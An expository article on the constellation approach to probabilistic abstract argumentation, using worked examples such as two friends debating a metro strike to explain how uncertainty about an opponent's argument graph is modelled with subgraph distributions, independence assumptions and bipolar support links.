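# The constellation approach to probabilistic abstract argumentation: modelling uncertainty about an opponent's argument graph

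## What is an argument graph, and why might two people draw different ones?

Abstract argumentation is a branch of logic and artificial intelligence that studies disagreements as graphs. Each argument is a point, and an arrow runs from one argument to another when the first counts against the second. A formal rule then picks out the arguments that a reasonable person could accept together. Most of the theory assumes that the graph is known, but in conversation it isn't. A doctor talking to a patient, for example, has to guess which arguments the patient has in mind and which of them the patient thinks conflict. The constellation approach represents that guess as a set of possible graphs, each with a probability.

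Suppose two friends are leaving a restaurant. The first three remarks below are from Hunter's *Introduction to Probabilistic Approaches to Computational Argumentation* (2022); the fourth is an addition.

- M: Let's take the metro home.
- S: There is a metro strike on.
- T: Most trains are still running.
- W: It's a warm evening, so let's walk.

S counts against M, and T counts against S. M and W count against each other, since the friends can't do both. With an arrow for each attack, the graph is:

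T → S → M ⇄ W

### Which arguments can stand together

The standard treatment of such graphs is Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. An argumentation framework is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R, the attack relation, is a set of ordered pairs of arguments. Here A = {M, S, T, W} and R = {(T, S), (S, M), (M, W), (W, M)}. The framework leaves out who spoke, in what order and how persuasively, because an argument's role is "solely determined by its relations to other arguments".

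In this field, a semantics is a rule that determines which sets of arguments in a graph a person can accept together, and an extension is a set that satisfies the rule. Dung builds several such rules from two ideas, conflict-freeness and defence. The metro graph has the same shape as a worked case in Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin's *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, and the results below are theirs with the letters changed.

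A set is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks another member or itself. Of the sixteen sets one can form from four arguments, eight pass: the empty set, the four single arguments, {T, M}, {T, W} and {S, W}. (A strike is no objection to walking, so S and W get along.)

A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. T defends M against S but not against W. M defends itself against W by attacking it back.

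From here the definitions come quickly.

An *admissible* set is conflict-free and defends all its members. Five sets qualify: the empty set, {T}, {W}, {T, M} and {T, W}. {M} fails because it does not defend M against S, and {S, W} fails because it does not defend S against T. The empty set is admissible in every graph because it has no members to defend.

A *complete* extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. T has no attackers, so every set defends it, and every complete extension must therefore contain it. The complete extensions are {T}, {T, M} and {T, W}.

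The *grounded* extension is the smallest complete one, here {T}. There is always exactly one, and in a finite graph one can build it step by step: start with the arguments that nothing attacks, add whatever those defend, and repeat until there is nothing new to add. In the metro graph this stops after one round. T defeats the strike argument, but M and W attack each other, so neither is added.

A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Both rules give {T, M} and {T, W} here, but their results can differ on other graphs. If three arguments each attack the next in a circle, the only preferred extension is the empty set, and no stable extension exists.

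One can also tell the story with labels, as Caminada does in *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation*. Every argument gets the label in, out or undecided. An argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out, and out exactly when at least one of its attackers is in. If neither condition holds, it is undecided. Labellings that obey these rules match the complete extensions one for one, and the metro graph has three:

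| Extension | T | S | M | W | Semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {T} | in | out | undecided | undecided | complete, grounded |
| {T, M} | in | out | in | out | complete, preferred, stable |
| {T, W} | in | out | out | in | complete, preferred, stable |

Caminada reads a labelling of this kind as a "subjective but reasonable point of view", which others may disagree with but its holder can defend using the arguments they accept. The top row describes a person who thinks the trains are running, rejects the argument about the strike, and hasn't decided how to get home.

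Whether a person "accepts" the metro proposal therefore depends on the semantics. Under grounded semantics, M is not accepted. Under preferred semantics, M belongs to one of the two extensions, and one must still decide whether that is enough. People also disagree about how much these rules should require. Complete semantics requires people to accept whatever they can defend, but Yun and co-authors object that a person may rationally reject an argument out of mere doubt. On that view, someone who accepts W and takes no position on the trains has made no mistake, although {W} is not a complete extension.

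### Support is more than defence

Attack is the only link in Dung's framework, so one argument can help another only by attacking its attacker, which is called defence. In *On the bipolarity in argumentation frameworks*, Amgoud, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex treat support, where one argument counts in favour of another, as a separate relation with its own arrows. They illustrate the difference with reporters discussing a story. One says that the story is important and they must publish it. Another objects that it concerns a private person who has not agreed to publication. A third replies that she is a minister, so she isn't a private person. A fourth adds that the story concerns public health, which makes it important. The remark about the minister defends publication by attacking the objection, while the remark about public health supports publication directly. Without the objection, the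 remark about the minister would have nothing to attack and so would no longer defend publication, but the point about public health would be as good a reason to publish as before. It is less clear exactly what follows from a support arrow, and Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex concede that the notion has no single interpretation.

### One conversation, several graphs

Formal models of dialogue usually assume that all participants interpret the arguments and the links between them in the same way, and that each new statement connects to earlier ones as its speaker intended. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, call this the assumption of a universal attack relation. They consider it unrealistic in many settings, and the metro conversation shows why.

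The arrow from T to S depends on how S is read. A strike is compatible with running trains, so T attacks S only if S carries the unstated premise that a strike stops the trains. But the friend who mentioned the strike may have meant that decent people don't ride during one. In that case T doesn't attack S, and the graph becomes S → M ⇄ W with T unconnected. S and T now have no attackers, so both are accepted. S defeats M, which was W's only attacker, so W is accepted too. The grounded extension is {S, T, W}, which means the friends walk home, whereas the graph with the arrow left the journey undecided under grounded semantics.

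An argument with an unstated premise or conclusion is called an enthymeme. Mailly (2016), in *Using Enthymemes to Fill the Gap*, explains how enthymemes can lead two people to draw different graphs. If people stated their arguments completely in a formal logic, there would be little doubt about attacks, because logic alone would settle whether one argument's claim contradicts another's premises. But speakers leave out what they think the hearer already knows. When they misjudge this, the hearer fills the gap with something else and may draw a mistaken attack.

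Dung's opening example has such a gap. Two people whose countries are at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. One complains that the other's government doesn't recognise his. The other replies that the failure is mutual. "But your government is a terrorist government," says the first. Dung draws this last remark as an attack on the reply, and to explain why, he has to supply a rule that neither speaker states: whoever causes a state of affairs is responsible for it, unless the action was justified. A hearer who doesn't share this rule, or doesn't think terrorism justifies withholding recognition, has no reason to draw the attack.

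A hearer also can't recover the missing premise by logic. Any argument becomes valid if one adds the premise "if all that is so, then the conclusion follows", an old objection that Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) repeat in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*. Validity therefore can't separate a faithful reconstruction from an empty one. For the same paper, five annotators, with at least three on each tweet, marked whether 1,482 tweets about covid and immigration contained an enthymeme. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.516, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They shared written guidelines but still often disagreed about whether anything was missing, let alone what. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, since Pastor and Oostdijk attribute part of it to the difficulty of the task and only part to real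 differences in how people infer.

People also know different arguments. Suppose one friend has read that their own line is among the few that are closed. Call this argument L. In her graph, L attacks T, so T is out, S is back in, M is out, and the grounded extension is {L, S, W}. The other friend has never heard of L, so that friend's graph still has only the original four arguments.

Mailly thinks it is too strong to assume that two people will share everything they know, though he grants that if they did, a single graph could in principle hold it all, with their personal beliefs as additional arguments. Communication takes resources, arguments that an analyst extracts from online debates are likely to leave things implicit, and people sometimes withhold what they know for strategic reasons. The last difficulty looks the hardest to overcome, since a better channel of communication would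 not remove it.

Ambiguous wording can also lead people to draw different graphs, even when no one has hidden knowledge. "Most trains are still running" may refer to metro trains or to the suburban railway, and on the second reading it doesn't answer an argument about a metro strike. Polberg and Hunter point out that people in a debate may be ambiguous on purpose. They add that someone who reads the raw transcript of a television debate may perceive it differently from someone who reads a version in which an editor has identified and arranged the arguments.

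Even when the wording is clear, people can disagree over whether one statement bears on another. Mailly gives an example with three statements. Wikileaks reports that the US army has a secret plan to retreat from Afghanistan. The *New York Times* says the Wikileaks documents are fake. Noam Chomsky says that the media cannot be trusted on military issues. One reader trusts Chomsky most and counts Wikileaks as part of the media, so she takes his remark to count against the report and doesn't accept that there is a plan. A second reader also trusts Chomsky most but doesn't think Wikileaks is a media outlet. She takes his remark to count only against the *New York Times*, which defends the report, so she accepts that there is a plan. A third trusts the *New York Times* and considers Chomsky unreliable on the subject, so he rejects the report because he believes the documents are fake.

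Several theories keep a single objective graph and store the differences between people elsewhere, say in each person's values or preferences. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018) points out that these theories must assume one can distinguish a person who sees an attack and thinks it unimportant from a person for whom there is no attack. This can be hard to do, for example when a friend shrugs at the mention of a strike.

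*Computing consensus* (2014) discusses a related problem with mutual attacks. Two people may draw the same graph but choose differently between M and W. If neither can give a reason, the choice is arbitrary, and both would probably admit it. If they do have reasons, they disagree about how the arguments relate to each other, rather than about which extension of a single graph to choose, so each view needs its own graph.

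The modeller is a person who is unsure of someone else's graph, and the opponent is the person whose graph it is, even if the two are friends. The modeller may be unsure which arguments and attacks the opponent recognises, and the constellation approach represents this structural uncertainty as a probability distribution over graphs. Uncertainty about belief is different, since both friends may agree that T attacks S but differ in how strongly they believe that the trains are running. The epistemic approach handles this by keeping the graph fixed and giving each argument a degree of belief.

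## How does the constellation approach describe uncertainty about someone's graph?

The friend who said that most trains are still running wants to know whether the friend who mentioned the strike is ready to walk home. She is unsure of two things about his graph: whether T attacks S, which depends on what he meant by mentioning the strike, and whether he knows L, the argument against T that their own line is closed. Suppose she puts the chance that T attacks S in his graph at 0.6 and the chance that he knows L at 0.3. If she thinks the answer to one question tells her nothing about the other, she can multiply, and she gets four possible graphs:

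| Does he know L? | Does T attack S? | Probability | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | {T} |
| no | no | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | {S, T, W} |
| yes | yes | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | {L, S, W} |
| yes | no | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | {L, S, W} |

W, the proposal to walk, is in the grounded extension in every row but the first, so her probability that he accepts it is 0.28 + 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.58. The whole method is to list the graphs the opponent might have, give each a probability, apply the same semantics to all of them, and add up the probabilities of the graphs in which the argument is accepted.

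Dung and Thang's *Towards (Probabilistic) Argumentation for Jury-based Dispute Resolution* (2010) uses a version of the constellation approach to model a trial. The parties put their arguments to a judge, who decides which are legally permissible, and to jurors, who decide how much weight they deserve. Each juror has a set of possible worlds with probabilities. Only some of the arguments apply in each world, and deleting the others leaves a smaller graph. As *Understanding ProbLog as Probabilistic Argumentation* (2023) restates the model, the probability that a juror accepts an argument is the total probability of the worlds where the argument is in the grounded extension.

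In a 2011 workshop paper, *Probabilistic Argumentation Frameworks*, Li, Oren and Norman attached a probability to each argument and each attack, and computed the probabilities of whole graphs from those. Hunter developed the approach further in papers from 2012 to 2014, and Prakken, in *On Relating Abstract and Structured Probabilistic Argumentation*, credits him with the name. Grossi and van der Hoek pursued a similar idea in *Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games* (2012). They wanted a theory of debates in which the players are unsure of the attack graph itself, as when two politicians argue before a mixed audience.

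Rienstra (2012), in *Towards a probabilistic Dung-style argumentation system*, allows two readings of a probability, such as 0.3, assigned to an argument. It may be the probability that the evidence behind the argument is true, which suits a juror, or the probability that the opponent is aware of the argument, which suits someone modelling that opponent. The arithmetic is the same, but on the second reading the probability doesn't measure how good the argument is. Prakken gives the example of a listener who hears an argument with a missing premise and can think of two premises the speaker might have had in mind. The listener may find one of the completed arguments much stronger and still think that the speaker probably meant the other. Even a valid argument whose premises are certain can have a low probability in this sense, because the opponent may never have thought of it.

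### Which graphs are possible

The modeller begins with a graph G = (A, R) that contains every argument and attack she thinks the opponent might recognise. Polberg and Hunter define a subgraph of G as a pair (A′, R′), where A′ is a subset of A and R′ is a subset of the attacks in R that have both ends in A′. She can form a subgraph by deleting any arguments she likes, then every attack to or from a deleted argument, and then any other attacks she likes.

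If the modeller is unsure only about which arguments the opponent has, she needs only the *full* subgraphs, which keep every attack between the arguments that remain. If she is unsure only about the attacks, she needs only the *spanning* subgraphs, which keep every argument. Mailly's readers of the Wikileaks story differed only in the attacks, since they all knew the same three statements but linked them differently. A modeller can also be unsure about both. In the second row of the table above, the friend doesn't know L and doesn't think T attacks S, so his graph is neither a full nor a spanning subgraph of the graph with all five arguments.

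The number of subgraphs rises quickly with the size of the graph. The metro graph, with four arguments and four attacks, already has fifty. Sixteen of them are full and sixteen are spanning, and the whole graph counts as both.

A *subgraph distribution* is a function P that gives each subgraph of G a number from 0 to 1, with the numbers summing to 1. Polberg, Hunter and Thimm (2017), in *Belief in Attacks in Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation*, interpret P(G′) as the chance that G′ is the opponent's actual graph. The definition places no other condition on P, so a modeller can spread the probability over all fifty metro subgraphs or put it all on two of them.

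She has to draw G before she can delete anything from it. Suppose her friend dislikes the metro because someone once stole his phone there, and this has never occurred to her. Then no subgraph of G contains his argument, so his actual graph gets zero probability whatever numbers she chooses.

Uncertainty about whether an argument is present can also be expressed as uncertainty about an attack. Take an argument with a probability of 0.7. Instead of deleting it in 30% of cases, one can keep it in every graph and add a dummy argument, which nothing attacks and which attacks it with a probability of 0.3. When that attack is present, the original argument is out and can't defeat anything, so under grounded semantics the rest of the graph behaves as though the argument were gone. *A Possible World View and a Normal Form for the Constellation Semantics* (2019) contains a similar general result,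 that a "probabilistic attack normal form" is enough to represent any probabilistic framework of the constellation type. Still, a modeller may not want to rewrite her graphs like this, because a friend who has never heard an argument needs a different reply from one who has heard it and rejects it.

### From graphs to accepted arguments

Polberg and Hunter illustrate the calculation with a graph in which A attacks B and there is nothing else. It has five subgraphs, and they choose these probabilities:

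| Subgraph | Probability | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, with the attack | 0.09 | {A} |
| A and B, without the attack | 0.81 | {A, B} |
| A alone | 0.01 | {A} |
| B alone | 0.09 | {B} |
| no arguments | 0 | {} |

One can ask how likely a set E is to be an extension under a semantics σ. The answer is the total probability of the subgraphs in which it is one:

P_σ(E) = the sum of P(G′) over all subgraphs G′ that have E as a σ-extension.

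The set {A} is the grounded extension in the first and third rows, so its probability is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. The set {A, B} has probability 0.81, and {B} has probability 0.09.

Usually the modeller cares more about a single argument. The *acceptance probability* of an argument a is the total probability of the subgraphs in which a is accepted:

P_σ(a) = the sum of P(G′) over all subgraphs G′ in which a belongs to a σ-extension.

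A belongs to the grounded extension in the first three rows, so the opponent accepts A with probability 0.09 + 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.91. B belongs to it in the second and fourth rows, so the opponent accepts B with probability 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The probability that the opponent accepts A and nothing else is only 0.10.

B's acceptance probability falls 0.10 short of 1 for two reasons. With probability 0.09 the opponent knows B and rejects it because of A, and with probability 0.01 he doesn't know B at all. The acceptance probability doesn't distinguish these cases. Rienstra's labels don't either, because in each possible graph an absent argument is labelled "out", just like an argument defeated by an attacker. A modeller who wants to separate ignorance from rejection has to go back to the distribution and add up the probabilities for each group of graphs separately.

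Preferred semantics can give a graph several extensions, so the modeller must also decide whether an argument has to be in all of them or in at least one. Rienstra works out both options for two arguments, a and b, that attack each other. The opponent has a with a probability of 0.4 and b with a probability of 0.5, independently. The probability of having only a is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, only b 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, both 0.2 and neither 0.3. If the opponent has both, each argument is in one extension and missing from another. Requiring membership in every extension gives acceptance probabilities of 0.2 for a and 0.3 for b. If one extension is enough, the graph with both arguments also counts, and the probabilities rise to 0.4 and 0.5. Rienstra suggests reading the two values for each argument as lower and upper bounds, with the gap due to unresolved conflict between the arguments.

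A three-argument example from Hunter shows how the choice of semantics interacts with uncertainty about the graph. A and B attack each other, and C attacks B. Four subgraphs are equally likely: the whole graph, A with C, A with B, and A alone. Hunter gives the results for grounded semantics. The other two columns follow from the same four graphs.

| Argument | Grounded | Preferred, in every extension | Preferred, in some extension |
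|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B is present with probability 0.5, but its acceptance probability under grounded semantics is zero. If C is also present, C defeats B, and if C is absent, A and B are deadlocked. Only the outcome of the deadlock depends on the choice of semantics. C's acceptance probability is the same in every column because nothing attacks C, so it equals the probability that the opponent knows C.

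In the last column, A and B attack each other and their values add up to 1.25. Each value is the probability that the opponent's graph would *allow* him to hold that argument. The probabilities that he actually holds each one couldn't add up to more than 1, since no reasonable person holds both. Popescu and Wallner (2024) define acceptance this way in *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach*, so figures computed under their definition have the same meaning. In the metro example, under grounded semantics, the friend never accepts M, the proposal to take the metro, and he accepts W with a probability of 0.58. If one preferred extension is enough, M rises to 0.42 and W to 1. The modeller can then be certain that he could defend walking, but she still doesn't know whether he will agree to it.

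### Building the distribution from separate numbers

Li and colleagues ask the modeller only how likely the opponent is to know each argument and to see each attack. This is much easier than assigning a sensible probability to each of fifty graphs, which few people could do. Their framework has four parts: the arguments A, the attacks R (which they call defeats), a probability P(a) for every argument, and a probability P(r) for every attack. Each probability is greater than 0 and at most 1. They exclude 0 because an argument or attack with no chance of appearing can be left out of G.

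An attack can appear in a graph only if both of its arguments do, so its probability is conditional. P(a, b) is the probability that the opponent sees the attack from a to b, given that he has both a and b. Suppose he has each argument with a probability of 0.5 and would see the attack in 80% of the cases where he has both. Then P(a, b) is 0.8, and if having a is independent of having b, the overall probability that the attack appears in his graph is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2.

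Li and colleagues then assume that whether one argument or attack appears says nothing about whether another does, apart from an attack's need for its two ends. On this independence assumption, the probability of a subgraph G′ = (A′, R′) is a product:

P(G′) = ∏ P(a) for a in A′ × ∏ (1 − P(a)) for a in A but not in A′ × ∏ P(r) for r in R′ × ∏ (1 − P(r)) for r in D but not in R′

Here ∏ means "multiply together", and D is the set of attacks in R whose ends are both in A′. Each argument that is present contributes its probability, and each absent one contributes one minus its probability. The same rule applies to attacks, except that the product leaves out any attack with a missing argument at either end. Li and colleagues show that the products for all the subgraphs add up to one, so the formula always yields a proper subgraph distribution.

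A case from Popescu and Wallner shows why the restriction to D is needed. Four arguments a, b, c and d form a ring in which neighbours attack each other, and a fifth, e, is in mutual conflict with d. The opponent's graph contains a with probability 0.8, c with probability 0.9, and the other arguments with certainty. Three attacks are uncertain: a on b (0.7), d on e (0.5) and e on d (0.3). The graph that lacks a, contains c, includes e's attack on d and omits d's attack on e has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.027. The formula leaves out the 0.7 for a's attack on b because that attack cannot exist without a. If the formula also counted attacks whose attacker or target is missing, a's certain attack on d would contribute a factor of 1 − 1 = 0, and every graph without a would have a probability of zero.

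Popescu and Wallner also report that {a, c, e} is a complete extension with a probability of 0.72. One can check this without listing the 24 possible graphs. Whenever a and c are both present, c attacks b and d, the only possible attackers of the set, and the set has no other arguments to add. The probability is therefore that of having both a and c, which is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The probabilities in the two-argument example are very close to those obtained by treating A and B as independent. A is present with probability 0.91, B with probability 0.99, and the attack with probability 0.1 when both are present. Multiplying gives 0.0901 for the graph with the attack, 0.8108 for the graph with both arguments but no attack, 0.0091 for A alone, 0.0891 for B alone and 0.0009 for the empty graph. These match the original probabilities when rounded to two decimals.

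Li and colleagues introduce the model with a dialogue. A participant has the arguments a and b and is wondering whether it is worth putting a forward, given that saying things can have a cost. She believes the others know c with a probability of 0.7 and d with a probability of 0.3. Argument a attacks c, and d attacks a. Both attacks are certain whenever their ends are present, and b is not involved in any attack. There are four possible graphs:

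| Arguments present | Probability | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | {a, b} |
| a, b, c | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | {a, b} |
| a, b, d | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | {b, d} |
| a, b, c, d | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | {b, c, d} |

The argument a is in the grounded extension of two of the four graphs, so its acceptance probability is the sum of their weights, 0.21 + 0.49 = 0.7. Li and colleagues get the same figure, although they write that a is in the grounded extension of three graphs. The mistake doesn't affect their result, because the calculation uses the weights of the graphs and not their number. The probability is above 0.5 because the others probably don't know d.

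The others probably know c, but its acceptance probability is only 0.21. If c appears without d, a defeats it. It is accepted only in the last row, where d defeats a and so defends c. A participant who looked only at the 0.7 beside c would greatly overestimate the risk that c will be accepted at the end of the dialogue.

The same method works for other kinds of link, and Li and colleagues note that support links could have probabilities too. For large graphs, they estimate the sum by drawing random subgraphs instead of computing every term.

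### When arguments come in groups

Li and colleagues call independence a "critical simplifying assumption". A small test shows how much can depend on it. Suppose x and y both attack g, and there are no other attacks. The opponent certainly knows g, and knows each attacker with a probability of 0.5. Under grounded semantics he accepts g only if he knows neither attacker. How likely that is depends on how x and y go together:

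| Arguments present | x and y independent | x and y always together | exactly one of x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| g, x | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| g, y | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| g, x, y | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Acceptance probability of g** | **0.25** | **0.5** | **0** |

In all three columns, x and y each have a probability of 0.5. A modeller who collects a separate number for each argument can't tell which column applies, and if she uses the product formula, she assumes the first. In general, if the attackers have probabilities p and q, the acceptance probability of g can be anything from 1 − p − q (or 0, if that is negative) to one minus the larger of p and q. Assuming independence gives the single value (1 − p)(1 − q).

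Each column describes a plausible situation. The opponent may have picked up x and y from unrelated sources, which fits the first. If both come from the same newspaper article, people who read it know both and everyone else knows neither. The last column fits arguments with unstated premises. Prakken's listener, who can think of two premises the speaker might have had in mind, presumably believes that the speaker meant one or the other. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the product formula gives a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 that the speaker meant both arguments and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 that the speaker meant neither. Nearly half the probability therefore goes to graphs that the listener has ruled out. Unstated premises are one of the main reasons for being unsure of someone's graph, so this failure is hard to dismiss as a rare case.

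Shared premises cause problems even more often. Suppose x says that there is a strike, so no trains will run, and y says that there is a strike, so the stations will be locked. Both arguments require believing in the strike. Suppose the friend believes in it with a probability of 0.5 and, if he does, takes each further step independently with a probability of 0.8. He then has each argument with a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. By the product formula, he has neither with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But he has neither if he doesn't believe in the strike (0.5), or if he does and takes neither step (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02), so the true probability is 0.52. With ten such arguments, the formula gives about 0.006, while the true probability is still just above 0.5. The formula would therefore almost rule out the metro, even though there is an even chance that the friend doesn't believe in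 the strike.

Rienstra considers a case where one argument contains another. One rule establishes a, a second rule leads from a to b, and each rule has a 0.5 probability of being available. The argument for a needs only the first rule, so its probability is 0.5. The argument for b needs both, so its probability is 0.25. No one can have the argument for b without the argument for a, but treating the two arguments as independent would give that impossible state a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017) states the general constraint that an argument can't be more probable than any of the smaller arguments it is built from. The graph alone doesn't show when this constraint applies, because its points have no internal structure. The product formula would therefore allow a modeller to assign 0.3 to the shorter argument and 0.6 to the longer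 one.

Rienstra concludes that arguments built from rules can't in general be assumed independent. He assumes that the rules are independent, but admits that this too leads to "serious inaccuracy" in many real problems, since events often have common causes. Working from premises or rules to arguments therefore accounts for the dependence that comes from shared parts, but not for dependence between the parts. For example, someone who has heard of the strike is also more likely to have heard which lines are closed.

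How much the independence assumption matters depends on the question. In the dialogue above, it doesn't affect the participant's 0.7 for a, because a is accepted exactly when d is absent, whether or not c is present. It does affect the 0.21 for c, which depends on how often c and d occur together. If everyone who knows d also knows c, the probability becomes 0.3, and if nobody knows both, it becomes 0. The metro friend's 0.58 for walking also depends on the assumption. He fails to accept W only if he doesn't know L and sees the attack of T on S. With the same separate probabilities, that combination can have any probability from 0.3 to 0.6, so the probability that he accepts W can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

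A full joint distribution avoids the error. The modeller gives every subgraph its own probability, so if two arguments always occur together, the graphs with only one of them get zero. But she needs many more numbers. *Formulating Semantics of Probabilistic Argumentation by Characterizing Subgraphs* (2016) points out that a graph with n uncertain arguments can have up to 2ⁿ subgraphs, even before counting uncertain attacks. With ten such arguments, the product formula needs 10 numbers and the joint distribution needs 1,023, because the probabilities sum to one and the last is therefore fixed. With twenty, the product formula needs 20 and the joint distribution needs more than a million. For the metro graph, which has uncertain attacks, the product formula needs 8 and the joint distribution needs 49.

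Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro added in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks with Marginal Probabilities* (2022) that the numbers are hard to obtain as well as numerous. To fill in the table, an analyst needs detailed knowledge of how the arguments and attacks are correlated, which often nobody has. A probability for one argument is much easier to get, for example from statistics on how often people use it.

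The modeller needs fewer numbers if she takes only a few graphs seriously. She can list those and give every other subgraph probability zero, which is how Fazzinga and colleagues describe Dung and Thang's model. Four candidate graphs need three numbers, however large G is, and she can include any dependence she likes. This seems the natural choice for the friend outside the restaurant, who has two or three hypotheses about what the other is thinking and no opinion on the dozens of other graphs. It suits a doctor with thousands of patients less well, because some patient will hold almost any combination of arguments. For such cases, Rienstra suggests a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which events directly influence which others and needs numbers only for those influences. Ten arguments that share the strike premise would need eleven numbers, one for the premise and one for each argument's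 further step.

A modeller who knows only the separate probabilities can also avoid choosing among the distributions that fit them. According to lecture slides from SIPTA (2022), a society for research on imprecise probability, modellers almost always assume independence to get a single number. Fazzinga and colleagues instead compute the lowest and highest values that the separate probabilities allow. In their example, a lawyer is preparing for a trial in which the other side's witnesses may put forward arguments a and b, each with a probability of 0.6. A third argument c, with a probability of 0.4, attacks both. The set {a, b} is admissible only if both arguments appear and c doesn't. Under independence, the probability of this is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and the lawyer might decide not to worry. But if a and b always appear together, and only when c is absent, the probability is 0.6. If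 c appears whenever a and b both do, it is 0. The interval from 0 to 0.6 is too wide to help the lawyer much, and to narrow it the lawyer would have to find out whether the witnesses have been talking to each other.

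## How can uncertain support, and links of unknown type, be represented?

Suppose the friend who mentioned the strike adds that there is a football match tonight. He may mean that the trains will be packed, which counts against taking the metro, or that the city runs extra trains after a match, which counts for it. Or he may just be making conversation. To list the graphs he might have in mind, the modeller needs support links as well as attacks.

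A *bipolar graph* (A, R, S) adds a support relation S, also a set of ordered pairs, to the arguments A and attacks R of Dung's framework. The modeller can form subgraphs and distribute probability over them as before. Evaluating the subgraphs is harder because Dung's semantics depend only on the attacks, so adding a support link leaves every extension unchanged. The usual remedy is to derive extra attacks from the supports, drop the supports, and apply an ordinary semantics to the original and derived attacks.

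### How support turns into attack

Polberg and Hunter list several kinds of extra attack. In the table below, a solid arrow is an attack and a dashed arrow is a support or a chain of supports. Each pattern produces a new attack from x to z.

| Kind of extra attack | Pattern that produces it |
|---|---|
| supported | x ⇢ y → z |
| secondary | x → y ⇢ z |
| mediated | x → y ⇠ z |
| extended | x ⇠ y → z |

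Which of these to add depends on what a support link means.

On the *deductive* reading of support, anyone who accepts the supporter must also accept the argument it supports. If x supports y and y attacks z, anyone who accepts x must accept y and so can't accept z, which gives a supported attack from x to z. If x attacks y and z supports y, anyone who accepts x must reject y and therefore z, because accepting z would require accepting y. This gives a mediated attack from x to z. The new attacks can combine with supports to produce more, so *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (Müller, Vesic and Yun, 2026) adds both kinds repeatedly.

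On the *necessary* reading, nobody can accept the supported argument without accepting its supporter. For example, the proposal to use a travel pass depends on the argument that the pass is still valid. Anything that attacks the supporter therefore also attacks the supported argument, which is called a secondary attack. The supported argument also attacks whatever its supporter attacks, which is called an extended attack. A necessary support from x to y has the same effect as a deductive support from y to x.

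The *evidential* reading disregards some attacks already in the graph, whereas the deductive and necessary readings add new ones. In *Evidential Reasoning in Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Oren, Norman and Preece found some of the existing rules for bipolar graphs counterintuitive when the subject was evidence. On their approach, a person can accept an argument only if a chain of support connects it to evidence, and several arguments can jointly support or attack another. An attack counts only if the attacking arguments also have such a chain, and *Extension-based Semantics of Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (2014) calls an attack that meets this condition evidence-supported.

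Finally, a support can be *abstract*, meaning only that one argument counts in favour of another. This is closest to what people ordinarily mean by support, but it is the hardest kind to turn into attacks. Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro (2018), in *Probabilistic Bipolar Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, add only supported attacks for it, while *Collective Argumentation* (2021) uses supported and secondary attacks. Researchers also differ over whether the extra attacks can be used in defence. *Non-flat ABA is an Instance of Bipolar Argumentation* (2023) lets a set of arguments defend its members by direct and mediated attacks, and describes another approach that uses direct and supported attacks.

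Polberg and Hunter report that there is no consensus on which extra attacks belong with each interpretation of support, even for the more precise interpretations. They also knew of no study that had tested whether people who see a support between two arguments also see the attacks that theory derives from it.

### One link with three possible types

The modeller can add support to the constellation approach by letting each uncertain link be an attack, a support or absent, and giving each resulting graph a probability. Let a be the remark about the match, b the proposal to take the metro and c the proposal to walk. She is certain that her friend has all three arguments in mind and that b and c attack each other. She thinks the link from a to b is an attack with probability 0.5, a support with probability 0.3 and absent with probability 0.2.

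| Link from a to b | Probability | Grounded extension with supported attacks only | Grounded extension with supported and mediated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| attack | 0.5 | {a, c} | {a, c} |
| support | 0.3 | {a, b} | {} |
| absent | 0.2 | {a} | {a} |

Suppose b and c attack each other, and a may attack b, support b or have no link to it. If a attacks b, then b is out and c is in. If there is no link, b and c are deadlocked and only a is in. The choice of extra attacks matters only when a supports b. Since b attacks c, there is then a supported attack from a to c. If no other attacks are added, nothing attacks a, so a defeats c and b is in. Adding mediated attacks also creates an attack from c to a, because c attacks b, which a supports. Then c is in mutual conflict with both a and b, so every argument has an attacker and the grounded extension is empty.

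Adding up the rows gives the acceptance probabilities. With supported attacks only, a has 1, b has 0.3 and c has 0.5. Including mediated attacks as well lowers a to 0.7 and b to 0, while c stays at 0.5.

On the necessary reading, the support adds no attacks, because nothing attacks a and a attacks nothing. The deadlock between b and c remains, so b's acceptance probability is 0 and a's is still 1. The evidential reading can change the result for c. Suppose there is evidence for a and c, but b's only possible support is a. Then if a does not support b, b's attack on c doesn't count and c is accepted. The acceptance probability of c rises to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

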